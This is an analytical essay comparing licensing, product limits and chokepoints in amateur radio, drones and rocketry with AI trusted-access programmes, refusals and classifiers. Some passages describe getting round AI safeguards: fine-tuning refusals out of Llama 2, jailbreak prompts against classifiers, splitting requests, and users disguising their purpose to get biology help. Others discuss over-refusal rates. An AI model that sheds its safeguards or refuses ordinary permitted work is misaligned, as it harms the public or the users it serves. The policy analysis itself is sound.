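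Better evidence comes from driving. Between 1978 and 1981, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to a long driving course, a short one or none, and the courses made no lasting difference to crashes. Graduated licensing, which keeps new drivers off the road at night or stops them carrying friends until they have some experience, has a better record. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed the studies for the Cochrane Library in 2011 and found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year, though some of that fall must be because teenagers drove less.

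Driving is not much like operating a radio, and the Georgia result may not apply to a subject that beginners know nothing about. A new drone owner who has never heard of controlled airspace surely benefits from being told about it. Still, holding back the riskier privileges, as amateur radio's first step and rocketry's three levels do, seems to do more good than lecturing people about them.

### A competent person who means harm

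None of the exams in the three hobbies tests intent. A smuggler who studied for the remote pilot certificate would become better at smuggling by learning about weather, battery life and where helicopters fly.

Screening for intent is harder when offenders are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a licence and ten of them mean harm. If 85% of applicants pass an exam, whatever their intentions, about 8,500 people get through, and eight or nine of them mean harm, which is still one in a thousand. If the agency also runs a background check on all 10,000 applicants, and the check catches half of the ten but wrongly rejects 2% of everybody else, it turns away about 200 honest applicants to stop five. These figures are invented, but the pattern will be similar whenever the people worth stopping are few and look like the rest. Checking for a criminal record helps, but most people planning a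 first serious crime don't have one.

A licence can nevertheless deter a malicious person who would have to give his name to get it. That matters little in drone flying, where he can buy a drone and skip the paperwork. It matters a good deal where a supplier controls access, as with large rocket motors and hosted AI models. A determined person then has to lie to get access. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the scientists in that case had disguised their location and the purpose of their work.

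### The AI driver's licence

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal written when GPT-4o was among the strongest models, would require every user of an advanced AI system to hold a licence. To get one, users would take an online course on safe and ethical use, pass an exam and show identification, all in five to twelve hours and at little cost. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the syllabus. Independent organisations would issue the licences, governments would audit them, and companies offering advanced AI would have to turn away anyone without a licence. All users would hold the same class of licence, normally for life.

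The proposal compares several existing schemes. Many research bodies require a course before they release patient data. It takes about five hours, and the certification lasts five years. A British driving licence takes three to six months to get and costs roughly $2,000. A Swiss firearm licence costs about $56 and requires no safety training, but the police check the applicant's record. The proposed AI licence is most like the patient-data course, but adds identification.

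The proposal's main problem is that it omits background checks. It says a licence would most reduce two risks, malicious use and accidents inside organisations. It argues that background checks on American gun buyers work, and quotes research concluding that who may have a gun matters more than which guns are legal. But it leaves the checks out of the AI licence because they would add cost and delay and make the policy less popular. The remaining requirements could help with carelessness but would do little about malice, beyond recording licence holders' names, which the proposal lists as useful to later investigations.

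The proposal's scope is also wrong. It would require a licence for systems in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, though it acknowledges that this might need to be reconsidered. That category depends mostly on what a system is for, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A recruiter would therefore need a licence to use CV-screening software, while someone asking a general chatbot for help with a break-in probably would not.

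Widening the scope to general chatbots would fix that, but it would also bring in an enormous number of people. If a service with 100 million users made each of them take the shortest course, they would spend 500 million hours on it, about as much as 250,000 people work in a year. Nearly all of them would only want help with everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe or writing a covering letter. Candidates could also ask an AI system for the answers to an online exam about AI. The radio exam avoids this problem because candidates take it in a room with three examiners.

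*The AI Driver's Licence* admits that expensive or awkward rules could push users towards a black market or services abroad, and that the scheme relies heavily on other countries adopting it. Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because no company is there to check users' licences.

### Trusted access for security work

AI companies' trusted access, by contrast, leaves ordinary use open. The practice developed because the companies' safeguards were stopping defenders as well as attackers, whose requests often look alike. Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, one defender reports that Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request and pointed to an application form, and that approval came a few days later.

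OpenAI widened access to its scheme early. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification. Anthropic reorganised its own programme in October and set out the terms in its *Cyber Verification Program*. By the end of November the two companies had these tiers.

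| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant must supply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or business checks | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not the strongest |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate, stricter review | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Red with GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organisations | Approval for that model | GPT-6 Cyber |
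| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business checks and an account of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of a track record in security testing | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Tests on power grids, flight systems and the like |

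The gap between access levels can be very wide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of requests for advanced attack techniques that several models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue adds so little on these requests because it switches off the external filter that screens them but leaves in place the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse much less. Blue can still be useful, since OpenAI chose requests of the kind it reserves for Red, and most defenders spend their days on incident reports and patches. But the figures show that nearly all of the danger OpenAI's scheme controls depends on one decision, whether to admit an organisation to Red.

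Entry to Blue is closer to registration than to an exam. An individual must be 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. For organisations, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm first confirms the organisation's identity, and OpenAI then judges whether it is suitable. After approval, an administrator must still switch on the new abilities for particular staff or projects. The security key and the switches guard against stolen accounts, which would otherwise be the easiest way round the system.

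Anthropic does ask for evidence of skill in the Red Team tier. An in-house team can offer published research, a redacted report of an earlier test, or staff who hold certificates in offensive security. The best-known certificate, the OSCP, requires candidates to demonstrate their skill under observation, as the witnessed rocket flight does. They spend almost 24 hours breaking into machines on a practice network, then write up how they did it. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation needs two people with offensive security certificates, a business at least a year old, and a client reference or similar proof from the past 12 months.

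Rewarding skill in attacking with better attack tools makes little sense unless the applicant also has something to lose, as a firm does if it has clients, a registration number and a named officer who has signed the terms. So the certificates mostly help Anthropic to tell real testing firms from shell companies, and the conditions that come with approval provide the remaining safeguards. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data at every tier. It requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can expel participants for selling an unapproved service to customers.

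An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained more openly why an honest applicant might fail. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. The FCC has a similar but narrower restriction, since it will license anyone except a representative of a foreign government. Otherwise its test is very different. A schoolchild who answers 26 of 35 questions correctly qualifies as a radio amateur, and the volunteer examiners have no say in the decision.

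A published syllabus and a pass mark protect applicants from favouritism, and they suit a hobby in which the main worry is ignorance. AI companies worry about applicants' purposes, which an exam cannot measure, so they rely on judgement and reserve the right to reverse their decisions. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Someone it has turned down can reapply after seven days but has no equivalent of the judge who hears a drone pilot's appeal against a suspension. Anthropic also decides who counts as a defender while selling to defenders. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee admission to Daybreak, which offers some reassurance.

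The burden falls unevenly. Independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software find and repair many of the flaws, but apart from a few exceptions at OpenAI, they can reach only the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and heavy demand has lengthened it. To ease the burden, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September 2026 to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

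Neither company's published requirements include a test of whether the applicant can run an AI agent safely. This is the one place where the hobbies' experience with carelessness seems directly useful, because a capable agent with its safeguards lowered can do unintended damage. As good practice, OpenAI advises Daybreak users to keep agents away from live systems and the open internet, to state exactly which machines they may touch, and to have risky actions reviewed before they run. A candidate for the radio licence would have to answer questions on rules like these.

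### Biology

Biologists have a similar complaint about refusals and fewer ways round them. In August 2026 Anthropic was still redirecting certain requests from Claude Fable 5, then its top public model, to a weaker one. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects affected, and concedes that the model was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. It promised biologists trusted access. It also said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which explains both why researchers want it and why the company was limiting its use in biology.

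Organisations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its general models for life-science work, and must describe themselves and their plans. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, with two tiers, Research and Discovery. Each tier has its own safeguards, and the company decides which one an organisation qualifies for. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* mentions a separate plan for academic labs at American universities.

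These schemes license institutions. Cybersecurity has practical exams that an outsider can sit, but no comparable certificate shows that a biologist is both skilled and safe to trust with a dangerous question. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI therefore assesses an institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls, and accepts only selected customers that already have a contract with the company. It is reasonable to trust a university with good laboratories and a working safety committee, but the university employs hundreds of people, and OpenAI has to rely on it to know them.

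## Geofences and other limits built into the product

A limit built into a product applies to anyone who uses it, including a thief, a child or a buyer who has never read the rules, whereas a licence works only if somebody checks who the user is. The best-known example in the three hobbies is the geofence that DJI added to its drones in 2013, which could stop a drone at the edge of an airport. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the US with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI drones make up more than 96% of US drone operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, so the change affected almost all drone flying in the country.

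### How the geofence worked

DJI's software compared a drone's position, found by satellite navigation, with a stored map of airports, prisons, power plants and other sensitive sites. In *Prepared Statement*, Schulman (2017), who ran DJI's policy department, told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that a pilot nearing one of these sites first got a warning. Closer in, the drone overrode the pilot, stopped and hovered. It would not take off if someone carried it into the zone. According to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone that got inside anyway landed itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down.

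DJI graded its zones by how hard they were to enter. The table lists the four grades described by Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, and the number of drones they detected in each over Tampa, Florida.

| Zone | What the pilot met | How to continue | Detections in Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message | Keep flying | 227 |
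| Enhanced Warning | A message and a block | Override the block in the app | 129 |
| Authorization | A message and a block | Override it with a verified DJI account | 2 |
| Restricted | No flight | Ask DJI to unlock the drone | 0 |

(Zones overlap, so the counts add up to more than the 258 detections in the study.)

DJI banned flight inside a circle around each airport, and the circle's size depended on the airport. Just outside it, a drone could climb to only 66 feet. That ceiling rose with distance at a slope of 15 degrees and ended about a mile out.

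DJI expanded its geofencing map as incidents happened. In January 2015 one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds. Kedmey (2015) reported that within days the company said it would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and set up no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that in November DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums, and let pilots with a legitimate reason unlock some zones after registering a phone number and a credit card.

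No law required these limits. Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed making geofences compulsory in every drone sold in America, but his bill stalled. A lawyer Leswing interviewed thought the industry was acting partly to hold off harsh legislation. DJI's rival 3D Robotics introduced a geofence in the same week as DJI's upgrade, but most of the market did not follow. An executive at Dedrone, which sells drone-detection equipment, told Commercial UAV News that DJI's competitors Autel and Skydio had no comparable restrictions.

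### Blocking people who had permission

A map of sensitive places can't show who is allowed to fly there. The airports department of Ventura County, California, used a drone to inspect its airfields and watch for wildlife until the geofence stopped it, and the county had to work out an exception with DJI. A complete block over a wildfire would also have grounded the fire crews' drones. Schulman told the senators that "geography alone is not a good indicator of authorization to fly", and concluded that a geofence would always need exceptions.

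Getting an exception to DJI's geofences became more of a nuisance once the FAA had automated its own permissions. A pilot inspecting a roof near an airport could get FAA approval through LAANC almost at once, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Verge that about half of the urban land in the United States lies in controlled airspace (interview summarised in DroneXL, 2025). DJI kept staff on duty round the clock to handle the requests.

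DJI said the delays mattered most to rescuers. Its public safety director, Wayne Baker, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when nobody had time to explain their permissions to the company. DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death.

Robbins and Wallace, two of the researchers who studied Tampa, had already suggested a way to avoid the double approval. *Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations* (2019) recommended attaching an unlocking code to each LAANC approval, so that a drone could fly in the zone only if its operator had the FAA's permission. This required the FAA and the manufacturer to cooperate, and in January 2025 DJI was still complaining that its customers had to apply twice.

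### From blocks to warnings

DJI withdrew the blocks in stages, starting in January 2024 with the United Kingdom and the European Union countries that had published airspace maps in a standard format, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI (2025) then announced the change for the United States from 13 January, and for the rest of the EU in the same month. In November, DJI (2025) extended it to all remaining markets and said it would close the unlocking service in early 2026. The app now shows the old no-fly zones as Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot sees an alert but can carry on.

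DJI gave several reasons for the change in a follow-up post. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years none had made geofences compulsory, choosing Remote ID, LAANC and training instead. The company had seen no evidence of increased risk in the European countries where it had already made the change. The update also replaced DJI's own map, which followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, with the FAA's official one. The two maps did not always agree, which had confused pilots. Because the new warnings use the FAA's map, they are probably more accurate than the blocks were.

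Welsh pointed out that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from flying into restricted airspace. The comparison is weak because a Cessna pilot has a licence, many hours of instruction and a strong interest in avoiding a collision, while the typical hobby drone pilot has taken, at most, an online test that nobody can fail.

DJI also said that the geofence had always been an educational tool rather than an enforcement one, which is hard to reconcile with Schulman's account of a drone that overrides its pilot. Schulman, who had left the company by then, publicly criticised the change. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. In 2017 he had told the Senate that its benefit would "always be unknowable". Both remarks can be true, because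 nobody can count accidents that didn't happen, but people can observe where drones fly.

Tom Adams, a former counter-drone officer, wrote in Commercial UAV News that his team had seen dozens of pilots in restricted airspace switching their drones off and on, trying to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to reach them and explain why. Adams expected more incursions without the geofence, though he accepted that it had never kept out pilots who were determined to get round it. He works for DroneShield, which, like Dedrone, sells drone detection equipment, so both companies stand to gain from alarm about the change.

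DJI's answer to its critics, in Welsh's words, was that a geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor". That is true, but Adams was talking about confused pilots, who were careless or uninformed, and the block worked on them. A warning may work on them too if they read it, so the disagreement is about how many would click through it.

### Evidence on blocks and warnings

The Tampa study is the most direct evidence. For 19 days in February and March 2018, a DJI AeroScope on the roof of a commercial building monitored the radio links between DJI drones and their controllers. It recorded 258 usable detections of 77 drones. None was in a Restricted Zone, two were in Authorization Zones, and half were in Enhanced Warning Zones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a geofence protects an area only if it restricts the flight in some way.

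The finding about hard blocks is encouraging, but it has no baseline, because nobody knows how many of the 77 owners wanted to fly beside a runway. The number may have been small. The blocks also covered less airspace than the law did, since two drones appeared to enter the controlled airspace around Tampa's main airport without entering a Restricted Zone. At three hospital and office heliports downtown, DJI had drawn only Warning Zones, which had a radius of about a tenth of a mile and were not always centred on the landing pad.

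The finding about warnings is much weaker than it looks because the AeroScope counted people who saw a warning and flew, but not those who saw one and packed up. The count would be 129 whether 1,000 people saw an Enhanced Warning and it stopped 87% of them, or 130 people saw one and it stopped only one. Some of the 129 may also have had permission, which the researchers could not check.

The A50 study recorded one case that tested the geofence while the blocks were still in force. On 24 July 2024 the FAA closed the airspace over central Indianapolis for a few hours during an important visitor's trip. ASSURE detected two drones flying there during the ban, at times within about 200 yards of the protected spot. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, who could have had it unlocked. They were slightly more worried about the other, because it had a poor view of the site for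 security work.

ASSURE's data end in November 2024, two months before the American change, so its report calls the effect of removing the blocks unknown. It still predicts that incursions will increase, because DJI's drones are so common and some already fly over prisons and other protected places. The forecast is reasonable and comes from people who know the subject well, but they had no measurements to support it.

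DroneXL (2026) went further and linked the loss of the geofence to the high rate of altitude violations in the follow-up study, A83. But the earlier study had found many such violations while the geofence was working. DJI's blocks did not follow the FAA's altitude limits square by square, and Robbins and Wallace had recommended in 2019 that they should.

No published study appears to compare flights in the same places before and after DJI removed the blocks. Data from the receivers at A50's five sites could allow such a comparison for the United States. Europe offered a better opportunity because DJI made the change at different times in neighbouring countries. From January to June 2024, a pilot in France could fly past a warning while one in Finland met a block, so researchers could have compared incursions at French and Finnish airports over those months. They still could, if national authorities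 kept good reports. DJI says Europe showed no increased risk but gives no figures, and since November 2025 it has been removing the blocks in the last countries that could serve as a comparison.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the top floor of a parking garage in Santa Monica and flew it more than a mile and a half towards the fire to look at the damage. He lost sight of the drone, and it struck a Super Scooper, a plane that fills its tanks by skimming across water. The government of Quebec had sent the plane with a crew of two.

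The drone made a hole about three inches by six in the left wing. The crew landed safely, but commanders stopped all aerial firefighting for half an hour, and the plane was grounded for four days. Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. According to Courthouse News, a judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000 for the repairs and for the plane's rental while it was grounded.

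The FAA had banned drones from the area, and DJI's geofence was supposed to include temporary bans. Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025). One possible reason is that DJI drones received new restrictions only if they were connected to the internet while the pilot prepared to fly. The fire had started two days earlier, so a drone that had been offline since then would have had an old map. It is unclear whether that happened here.

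If the lawyers are right, the geofence made an already careless pilot more careless. A pilot who expects the drone to stop at a boundary has less reason to look up where the boundary is, and when the map is out of date, he takes the lack of a block as permission. This drone also weighed less than 250 grams, so it did not have to broadcast Remote ID, and the FBI had to find its pilot by other means.

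Akemann's was one of many drones flown over wildfires. The state fire agency told NBC San Diego (*Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*) that it knew of 125 drone incursions over wildfires from 2018 to 2024. In January 2025 there were 168 within days over the Palisades and Eaton fires, all before the blocks were removed. Officials may have counted more carefully over Los Angeles, where the fires drew more attention, than over remote forests. Even so, the geofence clearly let many drones through, and there is no record of how many it stopped.

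### Software locks, compulsory warnings and approved radios

DJI's geofence checked where the drone was. In 2020 the NAPA panel proposed a software lock that would check the owner, keeping a new drone on the ground until that person had registered and passed a knowledge test. The lock would reach buyers who had never heard of the rules, who probably made up most of the unregistered owners.

Under the proposal, the owner would only have to indicate that both steps were complete, which might mean ticking a box. A stricter lock could look up the owner in the FAA's registry, but it could not confirm that they had taken the recreational test, because nobody records who has taken it. In its 2021 reply, the FAA said that it could not impose locks without new regulations and had not decided whether to write any. It suggested that manufacturers might adopt locks voluntarily through an industry safety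 group.

The European Union made warnings compulsory instead. Its 2019 rules for drone makers require most classes of consumer drone above 250 grams to have "geo-awareness", which means that the pilot can load official airspace data and the drone alerts the pilot when it is about to cross a limit. The drone must also alert the pilot when its positioning is too poor for this to work. That covers one way a geofence can fail unnoticed, but not an out-of-date map. Hard blocks are optional, so DJI could remove its own without breaking the rules. Akemann's drone would have been too light for these requirements.

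Radio regulators have much longer experience with compulsory limits. Most transmitters sold in the United States need FCC approval, which covers only particular frequencies and power levels. In 2018 the FCC cited Amcrest for selling a cheap handheld radio that could transmit outside its approved limits.

Even in radio, regulators blocked people who had permission. During the CB craze, many users bought amplifiers to boost their signals far beyond the legal power. In 1978 the FCC banned the sale of amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 megahertz, a range that included both the CB channels and the amateurs' ten-metre band. Amateurs who had passed an exam to use that band could no longer buy a ready-made amplifier for it. Some makers sold a kit that restored the missing band to customers who sent in a copy of their amateur licence, much as DJI later unlocked drones. In 2006 the FCC narrowed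 the banned range to 26 to 28 megahertz, which no longer included the ten-metre band.

Since April 1993 the FCC has refused to approve scanning receivers that can tune to the old mobile phone channels, or that a user could readily alter to do so. Congress wanted to stop people listening to private calls. Phone companies have since switched off those networks, and modern calls are encrypted, but the rule remains. Schulman warned the Senate about this kind of problem when he argued that a mandate for today's best technology would discourage manufacturers from developing something better.

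The amplifier and scanner rules have lasted because the government imposed them. A manufacturer that stopped following them would lose its approval, whereas DJI could drop its geofences without anyone's consent.

### Refusals and filters

AI companies build two main kinds of limit into their products. The first is trained refusal, in which the developer rewards the model during training for declining dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. The second is a filter, usually called a classifier. This is a separate and often smaller model that checks the request, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous.

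A model's refusal habit is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the habit with it. The filter runs on the provider's computers, so they can leave it out. But refusals can also be removed. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of them from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, spending less than $200 on computing.

Filters can work well on a hosted model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a set of filters tested with 10,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards and obtain help with weapons such as chemical agents. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. In early 2026 Anthropic described a version that needed less computing power and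 had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

Even at these low rates, a filter on a large service would block many harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100, an invented figure, are serious attempts to cause grave harm. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would stop about 50,000 harmless conversations daily, or 500 for each dangerous one, even if it caught every attacker. A company may decide that this is acceptable for preventing biological weapons attacks, but it would not be justified for requests about fireworks.

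Crude refusal training can produce far more false blocks than that. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program. A version of Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Newer models do much better, but the security professionals and biologists who now complain of refusals have a harder problem, because their requests really do resemble an attacker's.

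DJI's geofences had an easier task than an AI filter, because a drone can measure its position to within a few metres and an airport's boundary doesn't move. A filter has to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker can change the wording or split the job into several requests. Neither limit can establish whether the user is authorised, because a drone's location doesn't show whether the pilot has permission to fly there, and a request to find a flaw in a piece of software doesn't show who owns the software.

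### Unlocking for legitimate users

DJI had four grades of zone, and AI companies use a similar system. They answer most requests, answer some with a caution, and refuse the riskiest. When Anthropic sent certain biology questions to a weaker model, the measure resembled DJI's altitude limits near airports, which let pilots fly, but not very high. Trusted access is the equivalent of DJI's unlocking service.

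DJI's experience suggests that delay can be a problem for such schemes. Its staff worked through the night, yet the company still counted the waiting among its reasons for dropping the blocks. A security team dealing with a break-in also needs access quickly, but the target approval time for Anthropic's Red Team tier is two weeks. A provider can reduce the problem by approving such teams before an emergency, just as fire departments could get approval from DJI in advance.

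The second concerns duplication. Pilots resented having to prove to DJI what they had already proved to the FAA, and the suggested unlocking code in each LAANC approval would have spared them this. AI has no equivalent of LAANC. A security tester usually gets permission from the network's owner, in a contract that the AI company can't quickly verify.

A partial substitute exists for websites. Some services that scan sites for weaknesses first ask the customer to place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. An AI provider could use the same check and lift its restrictions on attack techniques for that site alone. This would be much narrower than approving an organisation for everything, and someone who stole the customer's account could not place a code on other people's sites. It wouldn't help a researcher studying software that runs on a laptop, or anyone working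 in biology.

### Who can remove the limit

DJI told American customers about the change on the day it took effect. It did not have to consult the FAA, publish a safety assessment or measure the results, and the FAA said only that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". Critics suggested various motives, including a dispute with Washington over a possible ban on DJI's products, but the company denied that this was the reason. If Leswing's lawyer was right that geofences helped to hold off harsher laws in 2015, DJI had less to gain from them by 2025, when Congress was already moving against the company.

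Most AI safeguards have been voluntary in the same sense. A company that restricts hacking help can lift the restriction if customers complain or a competitor offers more. Under the version of its safety framework published in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

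Some laws now limit this freedom. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer can still weaken a safeguard if it gives its reasons, but it breaks the law if it drops one that its framework promises without changing the framework. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, but leaves them a good deal of choice over how. This partly answers Schulman's objection to mandates, because a developer can replace an old filter with a better one without waiting for a regulator to rewrite the rule.

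Both laws work best when outsiders can tell that something has changed. Every DJI pilot could see that the red zones had gone. But an AI provider can loosen a filter without any visible sign, and only people who make borderline requests would notice. Independent testers could send each hosted model the same set of borderline requests every month and publish how many it answered. This would also provide the before-and-after comparison that is still missing for drones.

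## Controlled materials and home-built equipment

A chokepoint is a scarce input that every user needs and only a few suppliers provide. Regulating those suppliers also affects people who would ignore a requirement to register. The FCC relied on a chokepoint when it stopped licensing CB radio users but kept enforcing its standards against radio manufacturers.

High-power rocketry has the clearest chokepoint of the three hobbies, which is the motor. Flyers can build a rocket's body from cardboard tubing and plywood, which no agency could ration, but only a handful of companies make high-power motors. From 1971 to 2009, the federal government classed the propellant in these motors as an explosive.

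### The permit and the 62.5-gram limit

In 1970 Congress passed a law to curb the misuse and unsafe storage of explosives. The law covered anything whose "primary or common purpose" was to "function by explosion", and it required the government to publish a list of such materials. The first list, published in 1971, included ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP).

ATF's *Commerce in Explosives* (2006), a rule on hobby rocket motors, sets out what the listing required. Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling explosives needed a licence, and other people who acquired them needed a permit. Hobbyists who applied for a permit went through a background check and accepted inspections. They had to keep records, report thefts and store their motors in a magazine, a secure container built to ATF's specifications. Hal Ellis, the president of a local rocketry club, told News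 On 6 (2009), an Oklahoma television station, that agents came to members' homes, typically at night, to make sure they understood the regulations.

In 1981 ATF exempted small motors as "toy propellant devices" holding a "small charge", which it took to mean up to 62.5 grams (just over two ounces). The limit matched fire-safety guidelines and a consumer-safety regulation that NAR had requested. ATF mistakenly deleted the exemption from its regulations in the late 1990s but kept honouring it, and the 2006 rule restored it to the text.

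More than 90% of the motors hobbyists bought fell under the limit for ATF's exemption. ATF said it needed the exemption because of the number of buyers. Over 1.5 million people bought small motors in 2004, from about 10,000 shops, while the agency was supervising roughly 8,000 permit holders and 4,000 licensees for all types of explosives. Controlling purchases is useful only when there are few enough buyers for someone to check.

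About 120 commenters on the proposal called the 62.5-gram limit arbitrary. One pointed out that a person could keep 1,000 motors of 62.5 grams each, or 62.5 kilograms of propellant, without a permit but would need a permit for a single 62.6-gram motor. Others asked why the owner of an antique gun could keep 50 pounds of black powder, which catches fire more easily than APCP, without a permit. ATF replied that Congress had written the black powder exemption. It defended the limit by saying that a rocket with a small motor had less range and did less damage, which is true of each rocket but doesn't address the point about the 1,000 motors.

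Compliance seems to have been patchy. ATF noticed that some of the people who wrote in had admitted, in signed letters, to carrying large motors across state lines without a permit, which was a crime. They probably did not know it was illegal, since they were writing to the agency that enforced the law. ATF tried to make compliance easier by letting a club hold one permit and one storage magazine for its members.

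### How fast does it burn?

Tripoli and NAR sued ATF in February 2000, arguing that APCP burns rather than explodes. ATF classified materials by how fast the reaction travels through them, using figures from a pyrotechnics textbook by the chemist John Conkling.

| Behaviour | Speed of the reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | Millimetres per second | A candle |
| Deflagration | Metres per second, below the speed of sound | Confined black powder |
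| Detonation | More than a kilometre per second | Dynamite |

For the appeal, the associations accepted ATF's view that both deflagration and detonation count as exploding. They disputed only that APCP deflagrates.

The burn-rate evidence favoured the associations. An encyclopaedia of explosives in ATF's own files gave rates of 3.81 to 101.6 millimetres per second for mixtures containing APCP, so even the fastest burned at about a tenth of the threshold speed. NAR put the usual rate in a hobby motor below 25 millimetres per second, so a metre of propellant would take at least 40 seconds to burn from one end to the other. Flyers who commented on the 2006 rule added that a blasting cap couldn't detonate APCP, and that unburnt propellant usually went out when a motor casing burst.

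ATF mainly cited reference works. Conkling's book gave rocket propellants as an example of deflagration, and a fire-safety handbook defined a propellant as an explosive. ATF's best technical argument was that propellant burns faster under the pressure created by confinement, and that a motor works by confining hot gas. Conkling stated in an affidavit that APCP could speed up to deflagration in those conditions. But the agency had not measured how fast APCP burned in a working motor, and it told the court that the law didn't require it to.

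In February 2006, the appeal court found in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* that ATF had never set a standard for deflagration. In its letter to the associations, the agency had said only that deflagration was "much faster" than ordinary burning. Judge Harry Edwards asked how much faster: "Ten millimeters per second? A hundred? A thousand?" He avoided saying that APCP was harmless or that ATF was wrong, and he noted that nobody could tell whether the mixtures in the encyclopaedia resembled hobby propellant. The court sent the question back to the agency and left APCP on the list in the meantime, because it had been listed long before the lawsuit.

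That October ATF confirmed its decision, this time with a threshold burn speed, and the associations went back to court. On 16 March 2009, in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms*, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that ATF had disregarded evidence that APCP can burn more slowly than the new threshold. He struck down the classification rather than send the matter back a second time, because the case was nine years old and he did not think that ending the classification would seriously threaten public health or safety.

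ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) announced in July that people no longer needed a federal permit to make, buy or transport APCP. Igniters and many black-powder products stayed under the old rules, so some flyers still needed a permit for their igniters.

### What ATF was afraid of

ATF's reasons for wanting to control the propellant had little to do with the argument over how fast it burned. In 2006 the agency described a scenario in which someone drives a truck to within a mile or so of a stadium, fires a rocket carrying explosives or something noxious, and leaves before anyone works out where it came from. It also said that APCP would make a good filler for a pipe bomb. It had tested large and small rockets but classified many of the results.

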